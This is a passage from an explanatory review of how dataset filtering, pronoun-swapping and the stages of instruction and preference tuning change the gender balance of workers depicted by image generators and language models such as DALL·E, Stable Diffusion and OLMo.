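OpenAI designed this correction to match the unfiltered dataset, including whatever imbalance it already had. Even a perfect correction would therefore have brought back a model that drew more male than female chief executives. OpenAI acknowledged this and treated bias in the original data as a separate and harder problem.

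### Looser filters in DALL·E 3

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for particular categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. The company said this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, who were over-represented among the pictures the broad filters had removed. Unlike reweighting, which makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, loosening the filters keeps more of those pictures in the data.

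The DALL·E 3 system card gives no removal rates and no comparison with a model trained under the old filters. It reports that people in the model's images tended by default to look white, young and female, and that OpenAI addressed this by rewriting prompts. But a generator can draw more women than men overall and still draw mostly men as engineers, so the looser filters may have done little to change the gender balance within particular jobs.

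Stable Diffusion offers a rough outside check. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that version 1.5 was trained on unfiltered data and version 2.1 on data filtered for sexual content. In Gupta and Brown's tests, men made up 77.0% of the workers drawn by version 1.5 and 77.3% of those drawn by version 2.1. The test was too small to rule out an effect from the filter. The odds ratio of 0.91 from OpenAI's captions would lower the female share from 23.0% to about 21.5%. With 2,000 images per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss an effect of that size. The two versions also differ in ways other than filtering.

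The overall share of men stayed the same from version 1.5 to version 2.1, but the average job's distance from an even split grew from 28.9 to 31.5 points. Later versions changed the overall share much more, to 81.0% men in SDXL and 70.1% in SD 3 Medium.

The case for looser filters also depends on how much protection strict ones provide. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on datasets with different proportions of unsafe pictures. They gave each model 9,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe output and 1,000 harmless ones. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's images were unsafe. Removing every picture flagged by one safety classifier lowered this to 16.6%. A much broader filter, which removed every picture flagged by any of four classifiers, discarded 14.7% of the data and lowered the rate only to 13.6%.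 For the harmless prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe regardless of how much unsafe material the training data contained.

These results give some support to OpenAI's move from broad to narrow filters, since the broadest filter removed many pictures to gain three more points of safety. But the models in this experiment learned mostly from AI-generated pictures, and a filter on web photographs may behave differently. Friedrich and colleagues have made their models and generated images available to researchers, who could use them to measure how the same filters affect the gender of workers.

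### Filters that match pictures with captions

Developers also filter image data for quality, usually by checking that each caption fits its picture. Web captions are often useless for training because many contain only the word "image" or were written for search engines. Developers typically use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, then discard the pairs with low scores. LAION, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, was filtered this way.

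Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this method on CommonPool, the raw dataset of a research benchmark called DataComp. From a version with 12.8 million pairs, they kept the 30% with the highest scores, as the benchmark's creators had done. The filter was less likely to keep captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" or "transgender" than captions with other identity words. It was also less likely to keep captions in languages other than English and material from websites with non-Western country domains.

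To study gender, Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 pictures through Amazon's face-analysis service and kept the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Filtering lowered the share of women from 41.3% to 37.9% (an odds ratio of 0.87). There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. A second way of assigning gender, based on CLIP itself, showed a smaller fall in the share of women, from 44.3% to 41.8%.

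Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys and more likely to pass the filter. Above the age of 20 the pattern reversed, and the gap between women and men was especially wide at older ages. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" when a group that is already scarce loses a larger proportion of its pictures. Pictures of workers mostly show adults, so the loss of women's pictures falls in the age groups that matter most for how occupations are portrayed.

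The wording of captions also affected which pairs passed the filter. A caption containing "career" or "technology" was more likely to pass if it also mentioned a man than if it mentioned a woman, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". This pattern would be expected if CLIP had learned to associate men with technology and gave higher scores to pairs that fit. Hong and colleagues are cautious about the cause, though, because pictures of different groups may come from different websites, and some websites write better captions than others.

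The audit also relies on software that guesses gender from faces, and it doesn't test an image generator trained on the data. Still, a CLIP filter may affect gender more than the sexual-content filters that get most of the attention, because it discards 70% of the data.

### Does the generator exaggerate its data?

Rebalancing the data is worthwhile only if generators follow it closely. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in one of the LAION datasets. About 42% were men, 35% were women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. For each of more than 2,000 social roles and occupations, they calculated the female share among pictures whose captions named it, then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 100 people.

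The female share in the data explained about 64% of the variation between categories in the generated images. This is strong evidence that generators learn from their data which jobs have a higher share of women, but weak evidence about how high that share is in the images they generate. The result is also a correlation, since Girrbach and colleagues did not train a generator on rebalanced pictures.

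Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked at the level. They chose 62 jobs, and for each they sampled 500 LAION captions that named the job and generated 500 images with each of four prompts. If the female percentage for a job is $T$ in the training pictures and $G$ in the generated ones, amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

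A positive value means the generator's output is further from an even gender split than its training data. The analysis left out jobs that leaned toward one gender in the data and the other in the output. Stable Diffusion 1.4 at first appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 points on average.

Much of this gap comes from comparing test prompts, which never stated a gender, with training captions, 59.5% of which did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, 40% of those whose captions stated a gender, and 10% of those whose captions did not. When the prompt didn't state a gender, 10% of the engineers the generator drew were women, the same share as in the training pictures with ungendered captions.

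Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions that state no gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

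On average, about a third of the apparent amplification remains in the last row, but the amount varies widely between prompts. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points with "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 with "A portrait photo of". When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without a stated gender. They treat these figures as a lower bound because almost no one writes prompts that way.

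Someone who types "an engineer" still gets an exaggerated result, since women were a quarter of the engineers in the data but a tenth of those in the output. The study does change the likely remedy, however. Adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise the share of women in the data, but it would mostly teach the generator what to draw when someone asks for a female engineer. To change the default, developers would need more pictures of women whose captions just say "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest something similar, rewriting training captions to resemble people's actual requests. CLIP filtering may work against this, because captions with the word "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time in the DataComp audit, about twice the overall rate.

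### Swapping pronouns in training text

With text, researchers have changed the training data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained a family of language models on the same documents in the same order and saved checkpoints throughout. They then went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the rest of training, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones and leaving everything else the same.

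They did this for the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, in models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens. They then tested the models on CrowS-Pairs and on an adapted version of WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations. In a typical item, a mover greets a librarian, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means it has no preference.

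The WinoBias score fell in every model, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at all sizes, most clearly in the larger models, and general language ability barely declined. So a change late in training can undo associations that a model has learned from hundreds of billions of tokens.

The swap removed masculine pronouns altogether, which is far more drastic than anything a developer would put into a product. This also makes the WinoBias result harder to interpret. On a test with as many "him" answers as "her" answers, a model that always chose "her" would score 0.5. A fall towards 0.5 might therefore mean only that the model had learned that "him" is now rare, while still associating librarians and movers with the same genders as before. This can't fully explain the largest model's result, because on such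 a test a preference for "her" would not by itself take the score below 0.5. Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the fluctuations in the CrowS-Pairs scores are real or due to an unreliable test. Before the swap, larger models were also less stereotyped than smaller ones on WinoBias but more stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more targeted experiment on the 1-billion and 7-billion OLMo 2 models. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned jobs for which the model had shown a bias. In one set of runs they made the pronouns feminine for stereotypically male jobs, and in another they made them masculine for stereotypically female jobs. They then tested the model by asking which of two workers a pronoun in a sentence referred to, so a general preference for "she" or "he" could not produce the right result.

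The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models and for both groups of jobs, and it shrank more in the smaller model. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three times, because even identical training runs gave slightly different models, and compared the results with runs on the original text.

Both changes came within the first 6,000 training steps, and the tests followed immediately. In a full training run, billions of ordinary documents would come afterwards and could restore the old associations. Pronouns are probably not the only source of those associations. In a parallel experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document in one stretch of training that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models still answered far more questions correctly than they would have by always guessing the most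 common answer.

A developer who wants balance can pair each sentence in the training data with a copy in which the gender is reversed. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes this approach for BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words. The researchers collected news sentences that contained one of 60 occupations and a gendered pronoun or name. They added a reversed copy of each, so that "the guy programmed at his computer" also appeared as "the woman programmed at her computer", and continued training the model on both versions. Every occupation in the added text appears equally often with women and men, so the implicit target is equal shares. To match the workforce instead, developers would have to swap the gender in only some of the sentences, in a different proportion for each job.

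None of these pronoun experiments counted the women and men in stories the models wrote, and the models had not yet been instruction-tuned.

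## Instruction tuning and preference training, stage by stage

Instruction tuning and preference training use far less text than pretraining, but they seem to change occupational portrayals much more than most corpus filters do. Two research groups tracked the gender of generated workers through these stages in OLMo models, and both found more women after tuning than before. They were less successful at tracing the increase to particular training data, and some of the increase may come from how they tested the base models.

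### How gender can shift by accident

In SFT the model learns to imitate example answers. If $x$ is a request, $y$ the example answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability the model gives that answer, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which means making the example answers as probable as possible. Names and pronouns count like any other words. If a request for a story about a surgeon comes with a story about a Dr. Elena Ruiz, the model becomes slightly more likely to write about women surgeons, even if the developer chose the story for its clear prose.

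Another model often writes the example answers, and the new model can pick up its tendencies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 tends to write engineers as women, Olmo 3 may learn to do the same.

Preference training works by contrast. Each training item has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and DPO minimizes

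$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

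If both answers in a preference pair are about a woman, her pronouns largely cancel out. If the preferred answer is about a woman and the rejected one is about a man, the model learns to favour the woman along with whatever made the answer better. The effect on gender therefore depends on the difference in the share of women between the preferred and rejected answers. Training can raise the share of women in the model's output even if only 40% of the preferred answers are about women, as long as the rejected answers have a lower share, such as 30%.

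Models do learn such accidental differences, including differences in answer length. In the preference data for OLMo 3, preferred answers tended to be longer, partly because AI judges favor long answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained on such data often become wordier, so they filtered the chat data to limit the difference in length to 100 tokens. Models would learn a difference in gender between preferred and rejected answers in the same way, but that difference is much harder to notice.

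For many of the OLMo 3 pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone judging the individual answers. They assumed the large model's answer would be better. Any difference in how often the two models write about women would then become part of the training signal.

The last stage for OLMo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task several times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing a number with the known solution. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Even training on equations could affect gender in stories, because it changes parameters that the model also uses to write them. The name RLVR is only partly accurate, because the training mix included general chat, which a language model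 graded. The grader's preferences could therefore affect the gender of workers in the model's writing, as they can in preference training.

Developers also choose which version of a model to keep. Ettinger and colleagues ran this last stage from two DPO candidates and picked the final model by its average benchmark score, the length of its answers and informal "vibe tests". Two candidates with similar scores could differ in how often they portray a doctor as a woman, so a choice made for other reasons would also determine how often the final model does.

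### The first OLMo model

Thaler and colleagues studied the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which the Allen Institute trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from its Dolma corpus. They retrieved 100,000 documents from the corpus for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the job. Of the 28 occupations that leaned female, homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

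They then tested three checkpoints: the base model, the model after SFT on the Tulu 2 mixture of examples, and the SFT model after DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of requests with preferred and rejected answers. Each checkpoint received 23 prompts per job, of which 13 were neutral, 5 described a capable worker and 5 an incompetent one. With four decoding settings and 50 outputs for each combination, this produced just over 3 million texts.

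The table shows the STA score (the average distance from an even split) and the average change in the female share compared with the corpus.

| | STA score | Change in female share from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After DPO | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model exaggerated the male lean of its corpus. Because the STA score ignores direction, it hides how far the final model moved from the corpus. For business and finance jobs, the score was 0.26 in the corpus and 0.23 in the final model, which looks like almost no change. In the corpus, however, the score corresponds to about 24% women, and in the final model to about 73%. (The count of texts gives a slightly smaller rise, of 46 points, probably because the STA score counts gendered words instead.)

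The average increase is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The plain mean of the 22 sector figures for the final model is about 33 points, while Thaler and colleagues report 27.1 and don't explain how they weighted the sectors.

The increase was much smaller in manual work. Women went from about 12% of architecture and engineering workers in the base model to 70% in the final one, but only from about 7% to 27% of construction workers. The odds of a worker being a woman rose about 17-fold in architecture and engineering and about 5-fold in construction. This suggests that tuning affected the gender of construction workers less, and that the lower starting percentage of women doesn't fully explain the smaller increase.

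Thaler and colleagues found that 61% of the gendered associations with jobs in the Tulu tuning data were male and 39% female, a more even split than in Dolma. They suggest that this may explain the rise after SFT.

The figures for individual sectors fit this explanation poorly. Installation and repair jobs were 52% female in Tulu, yet only about a fifth of the SFT model's texts about these jobs showed women, no more than in the corpus. Computing and mathematics jobs were 72% male in Tulu, but the SFT model made at least a third of these workers women, and nearly half according to the STA score. The model may have learned from Tulu that women are more common overall, but it did not reproduce the gender balance of each sector.

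For DPO, Thaler and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback. Both sets leaned male, by an average of 12.8% for the preferred answers and 20.4% for the rejected ones. If these figures are the male share minus the female share, women made up about 43.6% of the preferred set and 39.8% of the rejected set, for an odds ratio of 1.17 between the two sets. DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so it could push the model to write about women more often even though the preferred answers lean male.

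The contrast is therefore in the right direction, but it is unclear whether such a small contrast could produce such a large rise. Training a model on pairs matched for gender would have tested the explanation directly, but Thaler and colleagues did not do this.

### OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues repeated this kind of study on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, with fewer jobs but one more training stage. They created profiles of workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, and asked the model for a narrative about each worker's skills, background, daily life and challenges. For half of the 19,200 narratives, the prompt stated the worker's gender. For the other half, it told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity.

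The odds ratios below compare each later checkpoint with the base model, using the narratives in which the model chose the gender. The last column shows what each ratio would mean for a job in which half of the base model's workers were women.

| Checkpoint | Odds ratio for a woman | 95% interval | Female share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
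| After RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

All three intervals are well above 1, so the tuned checkpoints clearly produced more women than the base model. Gadhia and colleagues also say the odds grew with each stage. The evidence for that is weaker, because the three intervals overlap heavily and the analysis compares each checkpoint with the base model, not with the one before it. The later stages may still have had an effect, and comparing the checkpoints directly could be more precise because they all wrote about the same jobs. About 73% of the total rise, measured on the regression's logarithmic scale, had happened by the end of SFT.

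The differences between jobs were far larger than any of these changes. The odds that a worker was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The odds for a secretary were therefore well over a thousand times those for a carpenter, so tripling the odds for carpenters still leaves almost all of them men. The model produced a higher share of women than the US workforce has in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap grew after tuning. A university education also doubled the odds of a woman, an effect nearly as large as that of SFT.

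### Searching the training examples

Gadhia and colleagues also audited Dolci-Instruct-SFT, the roughly 2.1 million requests and answers used for instruction tuning. They counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs", and 2,239,724 male ones. Female words outnumbered male ones by 7.7% and made up 51.9% of the gendered words. A model that only reproduced this surplus would have odds of 1.08 to 1 for a woman, compared with 1 to 1 in balanced text. That difference is much too small to explain an odds ratio of 2.31.

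The total is also a poor measure of workers' gender, because it includes every mother and queen in the data. When Gadhia and colleagues used a classifier to label the gender of people in the 15 jobs, most of the jobs leaned male, including technical and leadership jobs, while secretarial and caring jobs leaned female. If the model had copied these associations, SFT should have made most workers more male, or at least no more female. They conclude that the word surplus is too small to explain the increase in female workers, and that the job mentions lean in the opposite direction.

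This conclusion is fair for the two statistics they collected, but it doesn't rule out the training data as the cause. The classifier for job mentions was run only on the users' side of each example. SFT teaches the model to produce the answers, which could portray workers differently from the requests. A user might ask about an engineer called "he" in one example and ask for a story about an unnamed engineer in another. The second example better predicts how the model will answer a similar request, but only if one reads the answer.

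The audit also left out a training stage. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 starts from a model that has already had SFT on examples with long written-out reasoning, because this improved its later performance. The rise between the base model and the SFT checkpoint could therefore come partly from those earlier examples.

Even a complete count might not predict the model's behaviour. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, including a version of OLMo 3, using simple requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, which included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the jobs keeper and librarian, and the word "lighthouse". Hamilton and Mimno then searched the data used to tune OLMo 3 and found these words in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories.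 "Elias" appeared about 53 times per million words in the tuning stories and 2,428 times per million in the generated ones.

A rare feature of the tuning data can therefore become common in the model's output. The eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO (counting only preferred answers) and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This shows why a small surplus in a corpus is weak evidence for or against a large effect on the output, but it doesn't prove that preference training caused the model to use these words often.

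Stock names may partly explain the gender of workers in generated text. A model that usually names its scientists Elara will usually write about women scientists, whatever the share of women in its training data. This is a guess, because Hamilton and Mimno did not ask for particular jobs, and Gadhia and colleagues don't report which names their workers had. It would be easy to check by counting names at each checkpoint.

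Alternatively, OLMo 3 may have learned the pattern from the models that wrote its training examples. Released assistants often portray a higher proportion of women than the workforce contains, and GPT-4.1 wrote many of the answers. Safety training might also contribute, since the SFT data include about 110,000 requests from three safety collections, some of which may teach the model to avoid stereotypes. Researchers could test either explanation by removing or replacing the relevant examples and repeating the training.

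### Stories with a stated gender

When the prompt stated the worker's gender, Gadhia and colleagues could compare how the model wrote about women and men with the same job and education. They measured how much stories for the same profile varied in content, how positive the sentences were (sentiment), and how favourably they presented the worker (regard). Sentiment and regard can differ because a cheerful sentence can still put someone in a lowly role.

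The table shows the average score for women minus the average for men, calculated from the regression results. The unit is one standard deviation of each measure.

| Checkpoint | Variety of content | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.23 | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| After SFT | −0.50 | +0.51 | +0.25 |
| After DPO | −0.44 | +0.40 | +0.49 |
| After RLVR | −0.49 | +0.44 | +0.37 |

The base model wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men, but tuning reversed this difference. Stories about men became 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied, depending on the stage. Stories about women became 0.27 standard deviations more varied after SFT, but after DPO or RLVR they were not clearly more varied than the base model's.

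Sentiment and regard fell for both genders after tuning, but sentiment fell less for women. The change in the regard gap between women and men was statistically significant only after DPO. Both scores may have fallen because the tuned models better followed the prompt, which asked them to describe the worker's challenges. The results suggest that the tuned models wrote more uniform and somewhat more flattering stories about women. The scores cannot show whether this uniformity comes from stereotypes or from something harmless, such as a plot the models often reuse.

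Most of these differences disappeared when the model chose the worker's gender itself. Variety no longer increased less for women than for men, and sentiment after SFT and RLVR shifted in men's favour. An audit would therefore need both prompts that state the worker's gender, to detect the difference in variety, and prompts that leave it out, to detect how the model portrays women when it chooses the gender.

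A worker's job mattered more than their gender. Teachers scored highest on regard and mechanics lowest, and the gap between them was 2.15 standard deviations, about ten times the gap between women and men in the base model. Workers with a university education scored about half a standard deviation higher on sentiment and regard.

### Does tuning cause the rise?

Both OLMo studies prompted the base model differently from the tuned ones, so part of the rise from base model to SFT may come from the change in prompt. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model fragments such as "The [occupation] works" and asked the tuned models to describe a suitable candidate or a particular person.

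Thaler and colleagues also counted only texts whose gendered words all indicated the same gender, which could add to the problem. Short continuations about a mechanic's day probably meet this condition at a different rate than full personal profiles.

In the first OLMo model, the average female share rose by another 16.6 points between SFT and DPO, even though the tuned checkpoints received identical prompts. This is the clearest evidence in either study that a training stage increased the number of women. In OLMo 3, the odds of a female worker rose by a factor of only 1.2 between the same two stages, and the intervals are too wide to be sure of an increase that small.

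A fairer test of SFT would give the tuned models the same fragments as the base model. Tuned models can still continue a text, although it is no longer their usual task. If the female share still rose, different prompts could not fully explain the increase.

The first OLMo base model under-represented women in most jobs, but the OLMo 3 base model gave women a larger share than the US workforce does in nearly all of the 84 jobs that Gadhia and colleagues considered before choosing their 15. Men were still the majority in some of these jobs, such as carpenter and mechanic. So at least part of the increase in women between the two generations of OLMo may have happened before instruction tuning.

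One possible reason is that the OLMo 3 base model has already seen instructions. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in a 100-billion-token stage near the end of base training, to prepare the model for later tuning. If these examples contain the same patterns as the SFT data, the "base" model would already show some of the effect of tuning. They publish checkpoints from before and after that stage, so researchers could check for a sudden change between them.

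The difference between the two base models may also come from their prompts. The OLMo 3 base model received a paragraph that mentioned gender and ethnicity as details to fill in and asked for an engaging, realistic story. The first OLMo model usually received only a few words. A long prompt that mentions gender and ethnicity may resemble text by writers who think about representation, and the model may continue it as those writers would. Running both base models on both sets of prompts would separate this effect from the effect of the training data.

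Differences in measurement may also contribute. Thaler and colleagues used word lists, while Gadhia and colleagues used a text classifier whose 90.5% accuracy is for all four checkpoints combined. If the classifier made more mistakes on the base model's less orderly text, the baseline for all three odds ratios would be wrong.

### Evidence from other model families

*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* introduces *OccuGender*, a benchmark that allows a comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions from five other model families. It uses 20 jobs with the highest shares of women in the United States and 20 with the highest shares of men. The researchers measured the probability of each gender directly, using 25 prompts that ask for the worker's gender and 25 that reveal it indirectly, for example through the pronoun in a sentence about meeting someone with that job.

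The table covers the indirect prompts, which are closer to storytelling. It shows women as a percentage of women and men combined, calculated from the average probabilities and leaving out answers such as "they".

| Model | Female-dominated jobs, base | Female-dominated jobs, tuned | Male-dominated jobs, base | Male-dominated jobs, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 69.3 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
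| Llama 3 8B | 57.5 | 89.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.3 | 86.6 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.4 | 95.0 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 89.1 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

In female-dominated jobs, the tuned version gave women a higher share in all five model families. In male-dominated jobs, women's share rose clearly in two families, fell in two and hardly changed in the fifth. With the two groups of jobs weighted equally, the overall female share rose in every family, which agrees with the OLMo studies. But in Mistral and Gemma, tuning widened the gap in women's share between the two groups.

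The OccuGender paper concludes that instruction tuning amplifies bias, mainly in female-dominated jobs. That is true if bias is measured against an even split between men and women. However, women hold 89.2% of these jobs, and three of the tuned models almost exactly matched that share, while the base models fell below it.

On the direct questions, answers became more stereotyped after tuning. The probability of a female answer for male-dominated jobs fell in all five families, including from 14.5% to 0.5% in Llama 3. A tuned model may treat a question that calls for a one-word answer about a firefighter's gender as a request for the likeliest answer, while a story lets it choose someone less typical. This could help explain why, after tuning, studies of stories often find more women while question-based tests find stronger stereotypes.

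These comparisons are limited to models from 2023 and 2024, and each tuned version combines several training stages, so the results cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. The researchers also found that models often associated sentences in the active voice, such as one in which the worker gives advice, with men. They used 50 templates to average out such effects, but that may not remove them completely.

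Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the stages in *Value Drifts*, although they studied opinions instead of gender. They tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and at regular intervals asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Another model judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the largest and fastest changes. With examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, one Llama model's neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. With the synthetic Alpaca examples, the same model's supportive answers rose by 15 points. Neither collection was meant to teach opinions, but the changes matched the stances in the data. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral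 and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Standard preference training then changed the opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That is fair for DPO on most measures, but less so for two other methods, which raised supportive answers about climate change by 20 and 27 points. The researchers attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers tended to take similar positions and differed mostly in style.

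To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now had a strong effect. When the supportive answers were preferred, support on immigration rose by 53 points in a model that already leaned towards support. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards them. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalizes large departures from the starting model. It hardly changed the opinions, even with these pairs.

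This pattern fits OLMo 3, where most of the rise in women came by the end of SFT. It fits the first OLMo model less well, because DPO added almost as many points there as SFT did. That model and some of those Bhatia and colleagues tested were trained on versions of UltraFeedback, so the same kind of preference data seems to have affected the gender of workers more than opinions. UltraFeedback's preferred and rejected answers took similar positions on political topics, but the preferred ones associated jobs with women more often, which could explain the difference.

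## Released assistants show more women but keep the stereotypes

Audits of other companies' released assistants broadly match the OLMo results. In most professional jobs, women appear more often than they do in the workforce, but the order of jobs from most male to most female stays close to the traditional one.

### Ten assistants and 106 jobs

Chen and colleagues collected their story openings from ten models made by Google, OpenAI and Meta. Across all ten models, women were the main character in at least 80% of stories for 35 of the 106 jobs, and men were for 5. For every model, men made up fewer than 20% of the characters in the median job, compared with 47.3% of workers in the median job in the US workforce. Some of the jobs that became mostly female, such as lawyer, are balanced or lean slightly male in reality.

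In the table, AMPD is how far each model's average share of men is from the workforce figure, and Kendall's tau is how closely its ranking of jobs matches the workforce and the human stereotype ratings.

| Model | Men's share compared with the workforce | Tau, workforce | Tau, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14.0 points | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17.2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
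| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | −21.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −22.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −28.4 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Every model's ranking of the jobs is closer to the human ratings than to the workforce figures. Where people believe that one job is more female than another but employment figures show the opposite, the models' rankings tend to match the belief. But the difference between a ranking's match with the ratings and its match with the workforce is often small. The 106 jobs make 5,565 pairs, and if there were no ties, GPT-4o's ranking would match the workforce order on about 77% of them and the ratings order on about 78%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has the largest difference, the figures would be 67% and 73%.

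The result in all ten models is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of them come from Google and probably share much of their training. The comparison may also favour the ratings. Participants rated the same everyday job titles that appeared in the prompts, whereas official categories fit those titles only roughly, and each poor match weakens the agreement with the workforce. The finding that both taus are well above zero in every model is more secure. The models raised the number of women but largely kept the usual order of jobs, as in the example of the five invented jobs whose odds all tripled.

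The share of men can differ greatly between jobs at the two ends of that order. Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four leading models of the time for 100 "inspiring" stories about each of 20 professions. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories, men were 1% of software engineers (80% in the US workforce), 1% of lawyers (61%) and 6% of chief executives (69%). Claude 3 Opus wrote no male software engineers or chief executives, but all of its butchers and farmers were men, although men hold a little under three quarters of those jobs.

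The word "inspiring" in the prompts may have exaggerated the result for the professions. Inspiring stories are often about someone who succeeds where few people like them have before, such as a woman running a company. But the word was also in the prompts for butchers and firefighters, and it did not bring women into those jobs.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and later tests cover only some of their successors. The six models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2026 still made most chief executives women, so the high female share has persisted for at least one prestigious job.

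*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that covers more jobs but older models. The researchers used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to produce more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. The prompt asked for name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary in separate fields, so the researchers could read the gender directly instead of guessing it from a name or pronoun.

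The models mostly gave each occupation a single gender. For DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile in the median occupation had the same gender. For GPT-4, the more common gender made up 99% of profiles in the median occupation. Gemini varied more, with a median of 89%, but in about half of the occupations at least 90% of its profiles had the same gender.

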